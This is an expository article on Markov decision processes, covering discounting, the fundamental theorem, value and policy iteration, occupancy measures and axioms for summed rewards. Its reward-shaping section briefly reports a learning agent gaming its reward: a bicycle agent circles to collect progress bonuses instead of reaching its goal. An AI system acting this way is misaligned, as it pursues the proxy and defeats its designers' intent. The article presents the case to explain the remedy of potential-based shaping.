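# Markov decision processes and their generalisations: what happens to optimal policies when returns are not sums of rewards

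## The standard model: states, actions and summed rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Its task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Operations researchers apply the model to stock-keeping and maintenance. It is also the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error.

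Summing the rewards is a convenient assumption. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes its appeal to practical motives, such as the precise theorems it makes possible, and adds that nobody has established that MDPs suit general-purpose use.

### Origins

The vocabulary comes from the American mathematician Richard Bellman. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) considered systems that someone steers through many stages, such as a production line or a department store's inventory, and called a sequence of decisions a "policy". Finding the best policy by listing them all and comparing their returns soon becomes impossible. Bellman observed that a decision maker needs only a rule that turns the current state of the system into the next decision.

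Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, applied the idea to a machine that wears out. At each stage the owner chooses whether to keep producing, inspect the machine or replace parts, aiming to minimise the expected cost per item. Lloyd Shapley had already introduced stochastic games in 1953. According to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, these were the first general dynamic model of a game, and an MDP is a stochastic game with a single player.

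Ronald Howard came to the subject through a study for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company on which customers should receive catalogues, as he recalled in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002). The model had about 50 states, transitions happened each season, and the reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. A mailing also affected which state came next, so the policy that earned the most in the coming season was not the best one. The model predicted that profitability would rise by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year, and the results after the full rollout were close to that. Because the work was proprietary, Howard (1960) used an invented toymaker to explain his methods in a book.

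### States, actions and transitions

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, defines an MDP by five things:

- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such transition;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

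Markov decision processes are named after the Markov property, the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller puts into the state. A machine that has run for a month without inspection is more likely to fail than one that a mechanic examined yesterday, so a model with only the states "working" and "broken" would violate the property. Bellman avoided the problem by including the relevant history in the state, which recorded, for each possible source of trouble, the number of items produced since its last examination.

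A run of the process produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of transitions, each made of a state, an action and the next state. The model assigns each trajectory a single number, called the return. Since chance affects the trajectory, the return is random, and the standard model ranks policies by their expected return.

### Three ways of adding up rewards

Let the rewards along a trajectory be r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. If the process lasts a known number of steps N, the return is the finite-horizon return, r₁ + … + r_N. This fits Bellman's worn machine when the owner has an order for N items.

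Other processes end at an unpredictable time, and the return is the total reward until then. Bellman's 1954 example has two gold mines and one delicate machine. At each stage the owner sends the machine to one of the mines, where with a known probability it extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold and survives. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. The owner wants to maximise the expected amount of gold extracted before the machine breaks. The best rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, and the choice at each stage depends only on how much gold each mine still holds.

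A sum of rewards can be infinite if the process can run for ever. Shapley ruled this out by requiring a non-zero chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players do. Play then ends with probability 1, and expected pay-offs are finite (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). With finitely many states and moves, there is a smallest stopping probability, so the chance that play is still going on shrinks at least geometrically.

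For a process with no natural end, the usual choice is the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no reward exceeds M in size, the return cannot exceed M/(1 − γ), even over infinitely many steps. Economists read γ as a price. In the example of *Infinite horizon MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, a person who is indifferent between one dollar today and s dollars tomorrow has γ = 1/s. The notes credit the use of discounting in MDPs to David Blackwell's work of 1965, which is hard to square with Howard's recollections. Howard says he solved the Sears problem for discounted present value, and by 1957 he was already writing his thesis. (He also solved it for average reward per season, a criterion for endless processes that needs separate treatment.)

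A discount factor can also represent the chance that the process continues, rather than impatience. Suppose that rewards count in full, but that after each one the process stops with probability 1 − γ. The agent always receives r₁. It receives r₂ with probability γ, and r₃ with probability γ² because the process must survive two chances of stopping. In general, the reward at step t arrives with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so it adds γᵗ⁻¹rₜ to the expected total, and the sum of these terms is the discounted return. *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function* (Mansour, 1999) proves this equality for bounded rewards. It also builds the stopping into the model by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the agent, with the remaining probability 1 − γ, to a "black hole" state that gives no reward and has no exit. The process lasts ten steps on average when γ = 0.9 and a hundred when γ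 = 0.99.

Discounting is equivalent to random stopping only in expected value, and only if the stopping probability is the same for every state and action. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted return is always 10. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the total reward might be 1 or 40, but it averages 10. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 10.

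The choice among the three returns also affects which changes a designer can make to the rewards without changing the optimal policies. As Grand-Clément notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a discounted process that never ends, because every trajectory gains the same amount. If the agent can prolong the process, the constant can change which policies are optimal, since an extra point per step gives the agent a reason to delay the end.

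### The two roads

A small example shows how summing rewards affects a decision. An agent starts down one of two roads, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. One road gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 5, and both lead to the same state, C. At C the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 4, and a gamble, which gives 7 or 0 with equal probability. The process ends after either action.

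| Road taken | Total after the safe action | Total after the gamble | Expected total of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 0 | 4 | 7 or 0 | 3.5 |
| pays 5 | 9 | 12 or 5 | 8.5 |

The agent should take the safe action after either road. The 5 from the better road adds the same amount to both options, so the comparison is still 4 against 3.5. Discounting would not change the choice, because it shrinks both rewards at C by the same factor. The spread of the gamble does not matter either, because under an expected sum a gamble that yields 7 or 0 is worth the same as a sure 3.5.

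### Kinds of policy

The most general kind of policy, called history-dependent, maps all past states and actions, together with the present state, to an action or a probability for each action. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state and possibly the time step. (Grand-Clément calls this "Markovian".) A stationary policy is a memoryless policy that uses the same rule at every step. A policy of any of these kinds is deterministic if it never randomises.

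At C, a deterministic policy with memory can follow any of four rules: always play safe, always gamble, gamble only after the road that pays 5, or gamble only after the road that pays 0. A memoryless one can follow only the first two, because it must act the same way whichever road the agent took. The agent visits C at most once, so letting the policy depend on the time step would make no difference here, and memoryless policies are in effect stationary.

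In a world with two states and two actions, ten steps of experience can take more than two million forms, and a history-dependent policy may need an instruction for each, whereas a stationary deterministic policy needs only two instructions, one for each state. Randomised policies can be hard to justify to the people who use them. Grand-Clément gives the example of explaining to a doctor why a random number generator should help to choose the treatment. Work on reinforcement learning often considers only stationary policies. Ding (2026), in the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, does so on the ground that an optimal stationary policy exists whenever transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action, and in the same way at every step.

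### What optimal policies look like

For finitely many states and actions and a discounted sum of rewards, Grand-Clément's "fundamental theorem of MDPs" guarantees an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every starting state. An agent can therefore restrict itself to stationary deterministic policies, the simplest class, without lowering its expected return. Other policies may also be optimal, since an agent can alternate or choose randomly between actions that tie. The standard model has seven properties, none of which is guaranteed when the return is not a discounted sum of rewards.

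- An optimal policy exists. This needs proof, because there are infinitely many history-dependent policies and a best one need not be among them. Imagine an agent with infinitely many states that can cash in at step n for 1 − 1/n, without discounting. It always does better to wait one more step, and no policy is best.

- It can be memoryless. At C, the road behind the agent has no bearing on the choice. Change the aim from the largest expected total to the best chance of finishing with at least 7, and the road matters: after the road that pays 0 only the gamble can reach 7, while after the road that pays 5 the safe action is certain to pass it.

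- It can be stationary. In an endless discounted process the problem from tomorrow onwards looks just like the problem from today onwards, so the same rule serves for both. A fixed horizon breaks the symmetry, and the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* accordingly says that strategies for finite horizons should depend on time. Few owners would overhaul a machine on the last day of its use. Putting the time step into the state restores stationarity, at the price of a larger state set.

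- It can be deterministic. The value of a random choice among actions is an average of the values of those actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

- It can be uniformly optimal, which means that one policy is best from all starting states at once. This is a stronger demand than optimality from a given start. If the best route from home avoids the harbour, a policy can be optimal for an agent that starts at home and still prescribe nonsense at the harbour. A uniformly optimal policy acts well there too.

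- It is time-consistent: a plan that is optimal now is still optimal when the agent reaches its later steps. Bellman made this his principle of optimality in 1954. Whatever the first state and first decision were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. An agent that resolves before setting out to play safe at C has no wish to change its mind on arrival.

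- It is cheap to compute. A model the size of Howard's, with 50 states, would have more than 10¹⁵ stationary deterministic policies even if each state offered only two actions. The Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the next reward and the values of the next states, makes it unnecessary to compare them one by one. One pass over all states takes on the order of the number of states squared times the number of actions, about 5,000 operations here, and the number of passes needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so far-sighted agents cost more. Howard ran such a calculation on a computer with vacuum tubes, and found it slow but economical.

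## Why summed rewards give simple optimal policies

At C, the 5 from the better road did not affect the choice because it was a separate term in the total. In the standard model, the rewards an agent has already collected are separate terms at every state. A short proof from this fact shows that some policy is stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal.

### Five facts about the discounted return

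Write G for the return from now on and G′ for the return from the next step on. The proof uses five facts.

1. The return splits into the first reward and the rest: G = r₁ + γG′, because r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … equals r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …).
2. Expectation is linear, so it passes through the split: E[G] = E[r₁] + γE[G′]. Only the average of the rest matters, whatever its correlation with the first reward.
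3. By the Markov property, the rest depends only on the next state. Once the agent is in s′, the same choices lead to the same probabilities of later events, whatever the path to s′ was.
4. The factor on the rest is positive, so the order of later options is preserved. A continuation with a higher expected return than another still has the higher one after multiplication by γ and the addition of r₁.
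5. The factor is below 1, so repeated updating converges. If an estimate of the rest is wrong by d, the resulting estimate for the present state is wrong by at most γd.

If γ is 0, later rewards do not count, so there is no order to preserve. Facts 4 and 5 both concern γ but are separate requirements. If a model's multipliers exceed 1 on some transitions, the order of later options is still preserved, but something else must guarantee convergence.

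### The Bellman equation

Let v_π(s) be the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the stationary policy π, which takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a). Facts 1 to 3 give

v_π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv_π(s′)].

There is one such equation for each state, so the values of a given policy solve a system of linear equations. If the agent takes the best action in each state, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

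V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour. The maximum makes it non-linear, and we have not yet shown that it has a solution, or that a solution equals the best expected return any policy can reach.

Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and at each step its owner either runs it or repairs it. The discount factor is 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
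|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good with probability 3/4, worn with probability 1/4 |
| good | repair | −2 | good |
| worn | run | 5 | worn |
| worn | repair | −2 | good |

The values V(good) = 40 and V(worn) = 30 solve the Bellman equation. Repairing is worth −2 + 0.8 × 40 = 30 in either state. Running is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30) = 40 in the good state and 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 29 in the worn state. The owner should therefore run the machine while it is good and repair it when it is worn, although an owner who looked only at the next reward would never repair it.

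### Proof of the fundamental theorem

The first step is to show that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. An update puts a list of values, one for each state, into the right-hand side of the equation and produces a new list. If two lists differ by at most d in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, so the updated lists differ by at most γd. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction.

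There is at most one solution. An update leaves every solution unchanged, but it also brings any two lists that are d apart to within γd of each other, so the distance between two solutions must be zero. Repeatedly updating any starting list leads to the solution. Each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the changes shrink at least geometrically and the lists converge to a limit that another update leaves unchanged.

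Let π be a policy that chooses, in every state, an action that attains the maximum. Such an action always exists because there are finitely many actions. This policy is stationary and deterministic, and V satisfies the linear equations for v_π. By the same contraction argument, those equations have only one solution, so v_π, the expected return of π from each state, equals V.

It remains to show that no other policy does better, even one that remembers the whole past and randomises. Suppose an agent follows such a policy for one step from state s, then stops and receives V(s′) as a final reward in place of all later rewards. Its history can influence which action it takes but, by fact 3, not what that action leads to. No action is then worth more than V(s), and neither is a random mixture of actions. Now suppose the agent stops one step later. This replaces V(s′) with one more ordinary reward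 and a later final reward, which together are worth at most V(s′) on average. By fact 4, the change cannot raise the total above V(s). The same holds however many steps the agent takes before stopping. After n steps the final reward has weight γⁿ, which tends to zero, so the total tends to the policy's own expected return, which is therefore at most V(s).

Grand-Clément proves the fundamental theorem in essentially this way. The argument holds for every starting state with the same policy π, so π is uniformly optimal. Time consistency follows, because a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal from the states it reaches later.

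The proof also identifies the other uniformly optimal policies. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states a version of the theorem in which a policy is uniformly optimal if and only if it always chooses an action with the highest Q. For the machine, the four Q values are 40, 30, 29 and 30. An agent that has learned them can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities.

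Mixing two policies that are optimal only from a given start can produce a worse one. In an example of Grand-Clément's, two routes lead from the start to a good final state. Each of two optimal policies follows one route correctly but would reach a bad final state from the other. A policy that mixes their choices equally in every state reaches the bad final state half of the time. Mixing uniformly optimal policies cannot produce a worse policy, because each of them chooses a best action in every state.

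### Value iteration

The existence proof also gives an algorithm, value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values, usually zero, and applies the update until the values barely change. The first updates for the machine are as follows (running is always the best action in the good state).

| Updates | Value of good | Value of worn | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | run |
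| 2 | 17 | 9 | run |
| 3 | 22 | 12.2 | run |
| 4 | 25.64 | 15.6 | repair |
| 5 | 28.50 | 18.51 | repair |
| limit | 40 | 30 | repair |

After n updates, the error is at most 40 × 0.8ⁿ. The true values are generally unknown in advance, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule that doesn't use them. According to Grand-Clément's bounds, the error is at most ε once an update changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ). For an error of 0.01, this takes at most 43 updates in this example, and would take at most 1,152 with the same rewards and γ = 0.99. Each update requires on the order of S²A operations for S states and A actions, so value iteration suits large models with moderate discounting.

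Repeated updates often give the optimal policy long before the values converge. After three updates, the values are 22 and 12.2, still about 18 too low, but an owner who chose the best action according to them would already repair the worn machine. The decision depends on the difference between the two values, 9.8, which is close to its limit of 10. The general guarantee is much weaker. If all values are within ε of the true values, the policy that is best according to them loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which would allow a loss of more than 140 here.

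### Policy iteration

Howard's method starts with any stationary deterministic policy, solves the linear equations for that policy's values, and then switches every state to the action that is best according to those values. It repeats the last two steps until no state switches.

Suppose the owner begins by always running the machine. The worn machine is then worth 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, and the good one 37.5. Repairing the worn machine is worth −2 + 0.8 × 37.5 = 28, more than the 25 from running it, so the owner switches to repairing the worn machine and keeps running the good one. The new policy has values 40 for the good machine and 30 for the worn one. No further switch improves these values, so the method stops with the exact answer after solving two small systems of equations.

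If a stationary policy is not uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every state, then changing its action in some single state raises the value of that state without lowering the value of any other. Policy iteration therefore cannot stop at a suboptimal policy. A single change may not improve the return from one fixed start, however, even when a better policy exists. Grand-Clément gives an example with two successive decisions where the agent gets nothing unless it changes both, so someone who tried one change at a time and looked only at the return from the start would see no improvement.

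Each round of policy iteration takes more computation than a round of value iteration. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of S³ operations, plus S²A for the switches. Modified policy iteration, a common compromise, replaces the exact solution with a few updates under the current policy.

Policy iteration usually needs few rounds. For a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no polynomial bound holds if the discount factor is part of the input, even when every action has a certain outcome and no state has more than two actions. In their construction, the successive policies follow the steps of a binary counter, so each extra digit roughly doubles the number of rounds. Each digit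 requires 118 more states, and with N states the discount factor γ is within 4⁻ᴺ of 1, so the result is no reason to avoid policy iteration for a model like Howard's. The number of rounds grows this quickly because the method switches all states at once using the same old values. Dantzig's rule, which makes only the most profitable switch before recalculating the values, needs polynomially many rounds in these deterministic problems, whatever the discount factor.

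### The linear programme and the occupancy measure

A third method asks how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state s and action a, the discounted frequency

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a after t steps).

The sum begins at t = 0, so the frequencies add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The designer can use Facts 1 and 2 to replace each reward r(s, a, s′) with its average r(s, a) over next states, and to group the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time. The expected return is then Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in μ.

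If the machine starts good and the owner repairs it whenever it is worn, the discounted frequency is 25/6 for running the good machine and 5/6 for repairing the worn one. These add to 5, as they should for γ = 0.8, and the expected return is 10 × 25/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 40. If the owner never repairs it, both states have a discounted frequency of 2.5, and the expected return is 10 × 2.5 + 5 × 2.5 = 37.5. Both returns match the values from the Bellman equation.

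A set of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances in every state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the discounted time in s′, and the right side is what starts there plus what flows in. To recover a stationary policy from μ, divide μ(s, a) by the total for state s, and choose any action where the total is zero.

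Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints, which is a linear programme. It has one variable for each state-action pair and one balance constraint for each state. The permitted values of μ form a region with flat sides, and a linear function on such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie. Each corner corresponds to a stationary deterministic policy. For the machine that starts out good, the region is a triangle, with corners for "repair only when worn" (return 40), "never repair" (37.5) and "repair even when good" (−10). An objective that is not linear in the occupancy measure may have its maximum away from the corners.

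Occupancy measures give a second proof that memory is unnecessary. Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* show that for any policy, with or without memory, and any fixed distribution over starting states, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same expected return, whatever the rewards are. But the memoryless policy depends on the starting distribution, so this argument alone does not produce a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. If the machine starts in good condition, both policies that repair it in that condition correspond to the same corner of the set of occupancy measures, because neither ever encounters a worn machine.

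A companion linear programme has the values as its variables. It minimises Σₛ v(s) subject to v(s) being at least the worth of every action in s, and its only solution is V. The sum has to include all states, because a programme that minimises only the starting state's value may overstate the values of other states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy based on such a solution has a return of 1/4 when 1/2 was achievable.

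Interior-point methods solve linear programmes in time polynomial in the length of the input. A discount factor very close to 1 greatly slows value iteration, but it adds only a few digits to the linear programme's input. A designer can also easily limit how often the agent visits a state by adding a constraint to the linear programme.

### Reward shaping

All three methods assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a long time to find a reward, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the bonuses instead of reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported such a case in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point,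 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

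The intermediate potentials cancel, so after n steps the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes as n grows because γ is below 1. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and so does the expected return of every policy. The optimal policies do not change, and a policy that was within 1 of the optimal expected return still is.

Klassen's (2016) slides on this paper illustrate the failure and the remedy with a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the end gives 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, moving forward and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the rider can collect more than 100 by going back and forth for long enough. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the forward move still gains 3 but the backward move loses 3, so the pair gives −2, as it did originally.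 Without discounting, the last potential does not shrink to zero over time, so the guarantee requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, whose potential is zero.

The ideal potential is V. For the machine, with Φ(good) = 40 and Φ(worn) = 30, the average shaped reward is 0 for running the good machine and for repairing the worn one, −10 for repairing the good machine and −1 for running the worn one. An owner who maximised only the next shaped reward would therefore act optimally. A designer who knew V would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of V may help. For a grid in which moves succeed with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempt makes about 0.8 squares of progress.

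Shaping of this kind has the same effect as giving the agent a better initial estimate of the Q-values. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values are based on the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards.

The only other change that is safe in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Ng and colleagues show that any bonus that does not come from a potential can make a suboptimal policy look best for some transitions and rewards. More changes are safe when the environment is known. For example, raising the cost of repairing a good machine from 2 to 50 does not change the best policy, since the owner should not repair it anyway. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999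 result by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies.

### Stationarity is the first property to go

With a finite horizon, the recursion runs backwards from the end. Let Vₙ(s) be the best expected return from state s with n steps left. V₀ is zero, and one update gives Vₙ from Vₙ₋₁. Only facts 1 to 4 are needed, because the calculation ends after finitely many updates and doesn't rely on convergence. The discount factor can therefore be 1. The optimal policy is still memoryless, deterministic, uniformly optimal and time-consistent, but its actions can depend on n.

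The value iteration table also solves the problem for a machine with a fixed remaining life. The owner should run a worn machine with three or fewer steps left and repair it with four or more. Repairing instead of running costs 7 immediately (the 5 forgone and the 2 paid), so it is worthwhile only if 0.8 times a good machine's later advantage over a worn one exceeds 7. That advantage is 8 with two steps to follow and 9.8 with three. Without discounting, repair is already worthwhile with three steps left.

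An agent trained on episodes of fixed length therefore needs to know how many steps remain. For example, if a machine is worn with four steps left and γ = 0.8, the optimal policy repairs it now and then runs it until the end, even if it wears out again. The expected return is 15.6. An owner who cannot see the step count gets an expected return of 14.45 by always repairing a worn machine, or 14.76 by never repairing it.

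## Which preferences a sum of rewards can express

The fundamental theorem takes rewards as given, but a designer usually has a goal and must find rewards that express it. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, such rewards always exist, because every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

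Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular deterministic memoryless policy, the designer can give +1 for every action that the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, mention this construction but want rewards that reproduce the designer's whole ranking of outcomes, including the bad ones. An agent that never finds the optimal policy still has to choose among the others, and the +1/−1 rewards penalise a scratched bumper and a collision equally.

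### The four axioms

In a given world, each policy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. The designer's preferences compare lotteries. Write L ≿ M if L is at least as good as M, and L ≈ M if the two are equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≿ M or M ≿ L. Indifference is allowed, but having no opinion is not.
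- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M ≿ N, then for some probability p, getting L with probability p and N otherwise is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L and M are each replaced by N with the same probability, below 1, the order of the two options does not change.

In the usual argument for independence, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets N or whichever of L and M it chose. If the agent gets N, its choice made no difference, and otherwise the better of L and M is still better.

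Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or lose it, and we set the utility of on-time delivery to 1 and of loss to 0. If the designer is indifferent between certain late delivery and a lottery with a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of loss, then late delivery has a utility of 0.7. A route on which the parcel is equally likely to arrive on time or late has an expected utility of 0.85, so it is better than a route with an 80% chance of on-time delivery and a 20% chance of loss, which has an expected utility of 0.8. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, called a positive affine transformation, is the only change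 that preserves both the ranking of lotteries and the rule of taking expectations.

Applied to trajectories, the four axioms give each trajectory its own utility, even if two trajectories differ only in their last step. They do not by themselves make that utility a sum of rewards. For example, the agent at C that wants the best chance of finishing with at least 7 satisfies all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it needs to remember which road it took.

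Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis would already hold if rewards could depend on the whole history. Each step's reward would be the change in utility it causes, and these changes add up to the utility of the trajectory. At C, the safe action would get a reward of 1 after the road with reward 5 and a reward of 0 after the other road. Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition, require a further axiom.

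### Memorylessness gives a reward and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose three such axioms, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is memorylessness. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries that start from s. Memorylessness requires that

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M,

where the dot means "followed by". The designer can therefore ignore the past when comparing possible futures.

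Together with the four axioms, memorylessness holds if and only if every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive reward multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory. To see why, fix a transition t and consider the lotteries L that can follow it. They have two possible scores, u(L) and u(t·L). Both scores of a lottery are averages over its trajectories, and memorylessness guarantees that both put the lotteries in the same order. The scores are therefore two utility functions for the same preferences, so they can differ only by a positive affine transformation. Its constant is r(t) and its slope is m(t).

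Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a model with this return an affine-reward MDP (AR-MDP). It retains the memoryless optimal policy. When the agent reaches a state, its past has added a constant to the return and multiplied the rest by a positive number, and neither affects which continuation is best. (The result assumes that the expected return of every policy exists, which multipliers above 1 can prevent.)

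### Additivity removes the multiplier

Suppose the road with reward 5 also has a multiplier of 1/5, while the other road has a multiplier of 1. The agent still chooses the safe option at C after either road, because 5 + 4/5 exceeds 5 + 3.5/5. But summing rewards no longer ranks whole trajectories correctly. The first road is better on its own, yet if a reward of 7 follows either road, the return is 5 + 7/5 = 6.4 on the first road and 7 on the other. If returns were sums of rewards, the trajectory with the better beginning would always rank higher when the endings were equally good.

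The additivity axiom excludes such cases. Take two lotteries. With probability p, the first gives τ₁·L and the second gives τ₁·M. Otherwise, they give N and K respectively. Additivity requires that their order stay the same if another trajectory τ₂ with the same final state replaces τ₁ in both. With N = K and an empty τ₂, this reduces to memorylessness. When N and K differ, the order also depends on how much better L is than M, so the past must not change that amount either.

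The proof that additivity forces m = 1 begins with a trivial indifference. A fair coin that decides between τ and nothing is as good as a fair coin that decides between nothing and τ. By additivity, the designer is still indifferent after putting a transition t in front of the first item on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½(nothing) ≈ ½t + ½τ.

In terms of utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). So m(t) is 1 unless every τ that can follow t has a utility of 0, in which case m(t) has no effect and can be set to 1.

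A designer can use this as a test. Suppose a coin picks the road, and the agent collects the safe 4 after only one of the two roads. The designer then asks whether it matters which road that is. Under a sum it does not, since the expected total is 4.5 either way. With the multiplier of 1/5, attaching the 4 to the road that pays 5 gives an expected return of only 2.9.

The standard discounted return satisfies memorylessness, with m(t) = γ for every transition t, but it fails the additivity test because an extra step multiplies the value of everything after it by γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define an MDP without a discount factor and treat discounting as a chance that the process stops at each step. Under this interpretation, the preferences are additive and γ is part of the environment. If the designer instead cares less about later rewards, the preferences are memoryless but not additive.

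Additivity also makes preferences easier to elicit. If a designer ranks only the lotteries over trajectories that start in one fixed state, that ranking also determines how to rank lotteries over trajectories that start in any state reachable from it. This is because the utility of a later segment equals the utility of the whole trajectory minus the utility of the segment before it.

### When only the final state matters

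Path-obliviousness is the strongest of the three axioms. Suppose lotteries L and M start from the same state, and one larger lottery contains L with the same probability that another contains M. The axiom requires that the preference between the larger lotteries stay the same when L and M are replaced with lotteries from any other common starting state, provided each replacement keeps the original's distribution over final states. It follows that two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good.

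The return of a trajectory τ from s to s′ is then a difference of potentials, u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s). To prove this, we choose a state s₀ from which every state is reachable and define φ(s) as the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s, since all such trajectories have the same utility. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so extending a trajectory from s₀ to s by τ adds u(τ) to its utility, which gives φ(s′) = φ(s) + u(τ).

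Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples of path-oblivious preferences, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges mark the whole performance. Swimming fits only if the state includes the clock, because any loop back to the same state earns zero total reward and the designer could not otherwise penalise delay. Potential-based shaping bonuses have the same form as these rewards when there is no discounting.

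### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom that has an adjustable multiplier. Their trajectories are histories of observations and actions, so the designer can state a goal before knowing how the environment works. For each transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ≈ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

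This is temporal γ-indifference. If γ(t) = 1, the two lotteries are equally likely, and the designer does not mind which one t delays. If γ(t) = ½, the delayed lottery must be twice as likely as the other for the designer to be indifferent. For example, let A be worth 12, B worth 6 and t worth nothing. Then t·A is worth 6 and t·B is worth 3. The left side is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 = 6, and the right side is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 12 = 6.

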